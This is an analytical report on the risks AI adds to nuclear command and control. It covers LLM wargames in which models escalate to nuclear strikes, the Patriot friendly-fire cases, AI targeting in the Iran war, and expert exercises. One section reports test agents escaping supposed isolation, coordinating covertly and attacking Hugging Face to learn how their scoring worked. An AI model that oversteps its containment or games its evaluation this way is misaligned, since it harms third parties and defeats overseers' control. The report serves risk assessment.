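Decision-support software of the kind General Cotton described could raise the chance of a launch by leaving out the option to do nothing, even if all its facts were correct. Officers who prepare the options by hand can make the same omission, so the risk that AI adds is the difference between the chance of a launch with the software's list and with the officers' list. A program that always put "no launch" first might lower the overall risk.

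### Language models in the leader's seat

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with AI agents based on five off-the-shelf language models. All five models escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict, and the agents sometimes used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Lamparth's design is more useful for judging how much risk AI adds, because a model's choices alone don't show whether a person would have chosen better.

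Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and longer games. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

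The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Each option had a number that the models could not see. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Returning to the starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450.

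| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Two results in the paper are both 95%, which helps explain why accounts of it differ. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling and threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for detonations, and reports at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

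The count of 20 games may slightly overstate the number with nuclear attacks, because two of the options above 450 are threats. At 850, a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. The table shows how far up the ladder each model went, so a model that made either threat without firing a weapon would still appear under tactical use. Payne notes that on three occasions a state threatened a strategic strike when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon.

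No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. A model that was losing might at most become less aggressive.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its highest action was typically 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. It reached 450 in only 17% of those games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, its typical maximum was 900, it reached 450 every time, and it won six games out of eight. On the last turn of one contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 chose a tactical nuclear strike, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, though its level of escalation hardly changed.

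The models' predictions are closer to what an adviser would supply than their choices of action are. Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were within 50 points on the ladder 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. GPT-5.2 underestimated the opponent by 200 points or more in 11% of its forecasts, and the other two in 6% to 8% of theirs. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike instead and won. An adviser with this record would sometimes tell a president that an enemy was about to hold back when it was about to escalate. But the opponents in these games were other language models, so the figures do not measure how well a model would predict a human leader.

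### How much of the escalation came from the game

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession tended to lose territory. A lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, and a game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides reached 1000 in the same turn. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they saw the results of earlier turns. Their refusal to make concessions may be partly a sensible response to these incentives.

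When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was also a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the action with something one to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 46 accidents in the tournament count towards the models' own rates. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars were accidents, after it had selected a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Payne says so in the text, but the 14% rate of strategic nuclear war reported for GPT-5.2 includes them and would otherwise be zero. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. Without the accidents, GPT-5.2's behaviour looks less extreme but still not peaceful, since it had already ordered several nuclear strikes in one of the two games.

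The effect of deadlines is hard to separate from the wording of the scenarios. The nine games without a deadline were about alliances and about rising and declining powers. The twelve with a deadline used different stories, some of which came close to recommending a nuclear strike. In one, the models read that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the deadline's effect. He does mention that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first of these scenarios, when no deadline was enforced, which supports his explanation. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

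The first scenario also resembles a false warning. Each side reads that the other is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, whatever the other side is really doing. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, ordered strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Both models had the same reasons to doubt the intelligence. There were too few games to show how often either would respond this way, but a difference this large would matter to an official deciding which model could help to assess a warning.

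In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame and expected similar escalation. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Over several turns, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Surprised, League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Their first result suggests that escalation depends on how researchers set up the game, though it doesn't refute Payne's result, since the scenario and rules were different.

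A commentary in War on the Rocks calls Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than the headlines about it. It calls it sweeping to conclude that AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation if armed forces build it into their decision systems. Concluding that the game's rules explain everything would also go too far. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. The models clearly differ, but 21 games are too few to say precisely how. Payne also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to replace these models soon, so the rates he measured would be a poor basis for approving or rejecting a later system.

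A model's behaviour in one kind of scenario may not predict its behaviour in another. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have found it cautious. Nuclear warning always comes with a deadline, so a test without one would be misleading about how the model would behave during a nuclear warning.

### Measuring what advice adds

The risk that an AI adviser adds depends on how its advice changes what people do. A model that would start a nuclear war if it were in charge might do little harm as an adviser to a sceptical president, and less than a usually sensible model that people had stopped questioning.

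Suppose a false alarm reaches a leader, and an AI adviser either endorses the alarm or disputes it. The chance of a mistaken launch is then

*q × a + (1 − q) × b*

where *q* is the chance that the AI endorses the false alarm, *a* is the chance that the leader launches after an endorsement, and *b* is the chance that the leader launches even though the AI disputes the alarm. The added risk per false alarm is this figure minus *c*, the chance that the same leader would launch with no AI at all.

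For illustration, let *c* be 1 in 1,000. An endorsement by the AI raises the chance of a launch to 1 in 200, and a dispute lowers it to 1 in 5,000.

| Per 100,000 false alarms | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|
| No AI | 100 |
| AI endorses 10% of false alarms | 68 |
| AI endorses 30% of false alarms | 164 |

With these invented figures, the AI makes the leader safer if it endorses fewer than one in six false alarms. If the leader trusted its endorsements more, that limit would be lower. A full assessment would also need a corresponding calculation for real attacks.

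Each of the existing experiments addresses part of this. Games between language models give a little evidence about *q*, because the models chose actions and seldom judged whether a warning was true. The aircraft experiments address the gap between *a* and *b*, but for a task far removed from nuclear war. Weiner and Kütt's simulation is the closest to *c*. It would be wrong to combine their figures, because they come from different participants doing different tasks.

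A direct test would have the same officers assess a series of simulated warnings, some true and some false, with the AI available for a randomly chosen half. They would have the same few minutes and the same kinds of sensor data for each warning. They would know the AI's error rate and have enough practice to believe it. Researchers would count the false alarms that officers accepted and the real attacks that they dismissed, with and without the AI. Another group could get help from an extra human analyst instead, to show whether any improvement came from the AI or just from a second opinion.

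The aircraft experiments already do some of this. They record each person's answer before and after the advice, impose a time limit, and include human advisers for comparison. Kahn and colleagues also used future officers. But participants did not know the adviser's error rate, its recommendations were right only about half the time, and the task was not nuclear. None of the experiments described here makes the full comparison for a nuclear decision. Armed forces may have made it with systems and results that they keep secret.

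The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes using experimental wargames to study how AI decision support might affect nuclear crises. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped move policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game can change minds, but to estimate how much risk AI adds, researchers would have to run the same game many times, with and without the AI.

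The number of trials needed grows quickly as errors become rarer. The following estimates assume independent responses and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public, 8% against 18%, would take about 170 false reports in each group. Detecting an increase in the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 would take about 2,300, and one from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 about 23,500. With experiments of a practical size, researchers could therefore identify an AI adviser that badly distorts officers' judgment, but they could easily overlook one that doubles the miss rate of a careful senior review, even though that would double the risk in the invented event tree.

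## Failures of automated and AI systems in use elsewhere

Operating experience might reveal errors too rare to detect in experiments of a practical size. But no government has published a record of AI failures inside NC3, so this section relies on indirect evidence from elsewhere. The most useful cases are an automated air-defence system, AI in a conventional war, and AI agents under test. All of them differ from NC3, but they are relevant to whether people can learn much about the risk of one technology from having accepted the risk of an earlier one.

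### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews mistakenly destroyed a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew.

The Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the rules for this mode came from. They came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation suited Safeguard, because in a nuclear war "risk tolerance is very high". The designers reused this approach in the Patriot, which works lower down,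 among friendly aircraft, where a mistaken shot is more likely and harder to excuse.

When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step, so crews switched it on. In Hawley's account, apparent success made the Army complacent, and it kept relying on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience.

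The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft also did not answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal, probably because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

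The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

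After this accident, commanders wanted to check again before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This precaution contributed to a second accident. When the system reported a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

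Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley attributes the missile report to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, which would mean that agreement between three posts did not protect it.

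The official review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three main shortfalls:

- the "friend or foe" system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises
- air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone"
- the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks

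The crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights rather than a heavy attack. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because the Patriots engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage.

Two of only 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistaken shootdowns. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the rate is about one in 20,000, which sounds very reliable. The two figures differ so much because real attacks were rare, as in the missile-warning example.

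Some of the weaknesses were known before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, reports that earlier tests had revealed the classification errors. Software upgrades did not fully fix them, and warnings about them did not reach crew training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let operators' awareness of other air traffic "atrophy".

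After the accidents, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view took the Patriot out of combat. The Army later added oversight and changed its training. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events did not follow the test script. He did not oppose automation, and thought that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to control every shot.

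### AI in the Iran war

The Patriot missile system follows rules that people wrote. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces also used newer kinds of AI, though officials have confirmed less about this than the press has reported.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort data. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop, he did not identify the systems.

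In a sworn statement in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System had enabled forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). Maven is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence for military planners. Stanley also confirmed that it used a version of Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI. The quoted passages do not firmly support the conclusion, drawn in several headlines, that Grok was used in the strikes. Stanley credited the 96 hours to Maven's "frontier workflows" and praised Grok's contribution to efficiency separately. He was also supporting xAI in a lawsuit over the power supply of its data centre, so he had reason to stress the military's need for Grok.

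The account of Claude's role rests on unnamed sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* describes a Pentagon memo of 6 March ordering commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. The memo confirms that the military had the products but does not show how it used them in the war.

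The most serious allegation concerns two American Tomahawk missiles that hit an elementary school in Minab on the war's first day, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in the investigation, speaking anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), blamed an accumulation of errors: outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI.

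According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The newspaper adds that no published evidence shows AI chose the target by itself. Officers working without AI might have made the same mistake with the same database. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

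Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Bloomberg account in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. If both accounts are right, the users relied on a check that the supplier had never promised. Officers in warning centres who read combined satellite and radar data could make the same assumption. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found anomalies. AI might therefore also have helped to prevent the strike.

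### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

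OpenAI's technical report on the incident came out the same month. The company had concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

These were tests of skill in cyber operations, so they are better evidence about containment than about how often an agent doing routine maintenance would do anything similar. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated, but the company learned of their probable role only after the victim made the attack public. Anyone proposing an agent to update cryptographic keys in NC3, one of the uses Long suggests, would need a more reliable way to confine it and to notice when confinement had failed.

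### Tracing, testing and reproducing errors

Investigators could explain the Tornado's misclassification because engineers had written the criteria down. Other kinds of software make this harder in different ways:

| Kind of software | Tracing an error to its cause | Testing in advance | Reproducing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Usually possible, because people wrote the rules | Good for situations the designers foresaw | Usually possible with the same input, unless hardware or timing caused it |
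| Machine learning | Difficult, because the rules come from data | Good for cases that resemble the test data | Usually possible with the same model and input |
| Generative model | Difficult, and the model's own explanation may be wrong | Limited, because the range of prompts and answers is open-ended | Uncertain, because many models choose words partly at random |
| Agent | Requires a record of every step, and may still fail | Weakest, because each action changes the situation | Often impractical, because the surroundings must also be the same |

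Suppose a machine learning model had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. Investigators could replay the radar data and see the same mistake, but they would have no criterion to tighten. They would have to retrain the model with more examples of descending aircraft, then check whether it had started to miss real missiles.

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), nuclear planners have generally preferred software they can predict and verify. That preference has limits as a safety rule. NORAD's system used no machine learning, yet after June 1980 its engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again. The Army knew about the Patriot's classification errors but still sent crews to war without explaining those errors to them. A learned model that makes far fewer mistakes could be safer even if nobody can explain its remaining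 mistakes, provided engineers have tested it under the conditions it will face.

### When the model changes

Maven shows how quickly the AI inside a military platform can change. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred government agencies from further use of Anthropic's technology. The company and the Pentagon had been disputing the technology's possible use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By mid-June, Stanley had told a court that Grok was in use on the same platform. The change had nothing to do with which model made fewer mistakes. An approval of "Maven" would have covered both models, including one that its reviewers might never have examined.

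Grok may be at least as reliable for this work. But the statement's evidence for Grok's value was its speed, and speed can hide the errors that matter most in NC3. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders in the Iran war "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

NC3 equipment stays in service for decades, while developers replace their leading models within months. Suppose each new model independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that testing misses. A programme that changed models every six months would install 60 of them in 30 years and have a 45% chance of at least one such fault. A programme that installed only three would have a 3% chance. The 1% is invented, but a small risk at each replacement can add up in this way.

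Testing also has to start again when a model is replaced. The thousands of error-free trials needed to demonstrate a low miss rate would count only for the version tested. Engineers can run the same trials on its successor, including every case the old model got wrong, but the successor may fail on cases nobody thought to include. This is a serious problem for standing acceptance, because even if premise 4 were true of every AI component in service today, it would have to be shown again for each replacement.

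### Frozen, isolated and narrow models

Supporters of AI in NC3 reasonably reply that nobody has to connect the latest commercial model to a warning system. A government could choose a model for one task, test it at length, keep it off outside networks, and fix its software so that it changes only when the government chooses. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in NC3 so far as narrow tools with tightly defined limits. A missile tracker of this kind could not plan an attack on another company's computers.

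Freezing a tracker would remove much of the risk from frequent replacement, but this works less well when the missiles and sensors around the tracker change. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its environment changes. British investigators of the Tornado's loss thought the Patriot's criteria should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, which would have meant an update for each new opponent. Freezing a program also does nothing to keep its data current, as the faulty record at Minab shows.

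Keeping a frozen model running for decades also takes parts, computers and people who understand it. Hays points out that digital NC3 depends on secure supply chains more than the old analogue equipment did. If the model came from a commercial supplier, the government would need its own complete copy and the ability to repair it. With Grok, the military is moving in the other direction. Stanley told the court that many military tools would suffer if Grok could not be "deployed, refined, and upgraded", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. He was describing the Pentagon's general use of AI, though, and NC3 could follow stricter rules.

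Isolation is the hardest condition to keep, because a warning system is useful only if it receives data. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. A frozen model that used this combined data would still be exposed to changes in any of those sources and in the software that merges them. Cutting the links can also make errors more likely. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was nearly isolated, and the inquiry found that its crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had known more about what was flying around them.

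The reply is strongest for a tool with stable inputs and a slowly changing task, such as predicting when a pump will fail. A missile tracker could meet the conditions for some years at a time. A language model that advises on a crisis could hardly meet them, because it would need current information about events unlike those in its training.

Approval could cover a particular version of a system, its data sources and its task, and lapse when any of them changed. A change in procedure should also end approval, since the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby changed how the whole system behaved without changing its code. Reviewers could scale their work to the size of the change, rerunning old tests after a small repair and starting afresh for a new model.

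Repeated approval would slow repairs, and crews might have to work with a known fault while officials reviewed the correction. They could avoid this if the rest of the system worked safely with the AI switched off. Otherwise, officials would be under pressure to approve whatever replacement was ready. There were signs of such dependence in March 2026. According to A News, a Washington Post source said the Pentagon relied so heavily on its AI platform that the government might use its legal powers to keep Anthropic's technology until a replacement was ready.

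## What experts judge acceptable, function by function

Officials who approve AI one task at a time need to know which tasks are the most dangerous. They have no public record of AI failures in NC3 to guide them, so they depend heavily on specialists' opinions. Three exercises in Washington brought specialists together in 2025 and 2026. The published accounts show broad agreement about the safest and most dangerous uses, but much less about early warning, planning and advice to leaders.

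### Three exercises in Washington

The Federation of American Scientists held a one-day workshop on 27 February 2025, where thirty people from government, Congress, universities, think tanks and funding bodies discussed definitions, research into risk, people's reactions to machines, and China. It held a larger roundtable on 10 February 2026, where people from industry also took part and two members of Congress spoke. Participants sorted the possible uses of AI into eight categories, from weapons research to force direction. The organisers circulated papers by specialists before each event.

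In an exercise on 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups to imagine four worlds about five years in the future. Its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes these worlds.

| Imagined world | AI in NC3 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive | Widely accepted, after AI errors nearly led to nuclear use |
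| AI Arms Race | Extensive and spreading fast | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only | Declarations and reporting, but hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Too weak to restrain the aggressive states |

In each world, groups considered strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising targets as conditions change). The designers urged participants not to "fight the scenario", so the exercise was a poor test of which world they thought likely. The document contains the scenarios and questions but not the participants' conclusions, so it is mainly evidence of what the designers considered plausible.

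States in the two stable worlds set different limits on AI. In the AI Stability Zone, AI helps commanders refine their response options but may not change or recommend target lists on its own. In Human-Controlled Stability, states keep AI out of decision-making and targeting altogether and use it for work such as logistics, maintenance and route planning. The designers evidently thought either set of limits could be compatible with stability.

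The Federation of American Scientists' summaries report conclusions but give no vote counts. They use phrases like "some attendees" and "commonly agreed", so a reader cannot tell whether 28 of the 30 people at the workshop held a view or only 16. The organisers chose the guests. The 2025 workshop and the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise also avoided classified information, so any participants who knew the real systems could not describe them.

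The participants' judgments were not independent either. In a paper for the 2025 workshop, Wolfsthal suggested that even a sceptic about automation might accept AI for predictive maintenance. According to the summary, maintenance then became a common example of a beneficial use. Participants may have agreed because the example is a good one, or because they had all received the same paper.

Experts who rank the uses of AI in NC3 get almost no feedback on whether their rankings are right, because the accidents they are trying to prevent are so rare. Their exercises are better at bringing out objections and hidden assumptions than at measuring risk. Agreement is still informative when it comes from experts who disagree about nuclear weapons in general. Wolfsthal observes that experts' opinions on AI in NC3 usually follow their "theological" views of nuclear weapons, and that debates become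 more constructive when people discuss specific uses.

### Agreement at the ends, disagreement in the middle

The table compares the two Federation of American Scientists events with the ranking that Austin Long proposed in his paper for the second.

| Use of AI | 2025 workshop | 2026 roundtable | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Little risk, possible safety gains | Among the uses to try first | Modest or negligible risk |
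| Communications | Useful for checking identities and signals; generative AI more worrying | No separate rating | Low risk for restoring message routes |
| Early warning | "Low-stakes" | Could raise the risk of accidental error | Modest added risk |
| Planning | Higher risk | No separate rating | Probably on the less risky side |
| Decision support | Higher risk | Possibly extreme risk | Riskier the more the software advises |
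| Launch authority | Off limits | Off limits | Extreme end of the scale |

Some entries in the first two columns are the Federation of American Scientists' own recommendations or policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse.

The 2025 participants concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the output. Lin lists similar conditions for less risky use. Predictive maintenance meets both sets of conditions. But a low-risk function can include a dangerous task, such as updating cryptographic keys, which Long counts as force management. A wrong key might prevent a crew from confirming a genuine order, and a stolen key might help someone forge one.

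NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and recommends avoiding it, which was also the conclusion at both events.

The workshop's summary calls "classic" rule-based software that combines streams of early-warning data "low-stakes", which is surprising after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Participants at the 2026 roundtable thought AI that merged warning data might increase the risk of accidental error. Long was comparing AI with today's semi-automated assessment, which already produces false alarms. These judgments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different software and different baselines.

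Shanahan worries about how the merged data will affect the people who use it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes his warning that AI's cohesive picture of military operations "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

A single rating for situation monitoring can also hide opposite effects on stability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes earlier warning of an attack as stabilising but tracking a rival's nuclear forces as potentially destabilising.

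The split over planning has a similar explanation. Participants in the 2025 workshop were thinking of software that helps to write war plans and menus of options, which would need reliable data on an enemy's capabilities and likely threats. Long was thinking of sorting satellite images and choosing routes for bombers, where AI or other modelling tools already help. He suggests that AI might reduce errors like the one that led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The strike on the school at Minab is a reason for caution, since an outdated record can mislead software as well as people.

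Decision support is the hardest function to rate, because it ranges from a reference book to an adviser. Long imagines changing the president's Black Book in steps:

1. the same information on a tablet
2. three-dimensional displays in place of diagrams and text
3. links to other databases
4. information the president seems to want but has not asked for
5. recommended courses of action, with arguments for and against

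Wolfsthal thinks each step is potentially reasonable and probably riskier than the last. Even the early steps carry risk. He compares a green box labeled "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red alert about launch preparations. Both might describe the same satellite image, but a president could react to them very differently. He also points out that Congress has often confirmed or promoted a president's human advisers, a democratic check that software lacks.

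Experts also disagree about speed. Supporters of decision support often want faster answers, but a speaker at the 2026 roundtable said that delaying a response to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis, because it leaves time for diplomacy through human channels.

### Two versions of zero tolerance

Some experts say that no level of risk is tolerable in nuclear command. MeriTalk reported a debate between two of them in January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Sarah Mineiro, of the think tank's Aerospace Security Project, called herself relatively tolerant of risk but said nuclear command and control was the one area where "I will never choose to accept risk". Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued that AI could not meet a standard that allows no accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

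Scharre and Mineiro drew opposite conclusions from this shared standard. Scharre opposed all uses of AI in nuclear command and control. He said AI suits repeatable tasks such as landing an aeroplane, but lacks human judgment in new situations and is open to hacking and manipulation. Mineiro wanted more AI everywhere except in the release of weapons. Her examples included processing images, modelling nuclear scenarios and using algorithms to assess whether an attack is under way.

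Mineiro's list is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of her standard. An algorithm that assesses attacks could produce a false alarm, and a president could act on it, even if only humans could release the weapons. Her position makes more sense if "zero" refers to the machine's authority to launch rather than the probability of a mistaken launch.

Scharre's position is more consistent, but taken literally it would also require removing software already in use. Removing AI would raise the risk if the equipment that replaced it made more mistakes. Scharre may also have stated his position more strongly because he was in a formal debate. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command presents both opportunities and risks.

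Zero tolerance is easier to defend as a rule that officials presume an AI component is unsafe until its supporters show that it adds no risk. Some participants with government experience at the 2025 workshop thought officials already lean this way, because people are unwilling to take risks with NC3. They also suggested that older leaders would be slow to trust AI, but other participants disagreed, saying that leaders are often keener on it than their staff are.

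### Approval function by function

Long and Lin would judge each use separately, accepting some and rejecting others. Saltini and Pan would also allow some AI, but only if the whole system stayed under a numerical limit. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would approve particular uses too, but he would allow AI closer to a nuclear decision than many others who take that approach.

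Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes giving a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. He would also deny AI the authority to determine courses of action or sets of targets. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to estimate how an enemy would react to an American strike. He gives an invented example in which American forces destroy a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons, and a model forecasts the response:

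| Possible Chinese response | Forecast probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

A commander would treat this forecast as one input among others. After a Chinese nuclear attack, the commander might also ask the model which retaliatory strike would be most likely to end the war. Peters concludes that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

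That condition is hard to verify. The forecast gives a 12% chance of a nuclear response. Showing that the true figure was 12% rather than 6% would take well over 100 comparable crises, at the statistical standard used earlier for experiments on advice, and there have been none. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher who runs language models through hundreds of simulated nuclear crises writes: "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." Such simulations can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but they don't show how likely it is.

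Peters could answer that human planners have no record of such wars either, and must still guess how China would react. A model might help if it made them list more possibilities or explain their assumptions. But they may mistake a figure like "12%" for a measurement, when they would recognize a general's "probably not" as an opinion. Ranking retaliatory strikes by how likely they are to end a war is also close to recommending one, even if a human formally chooses.

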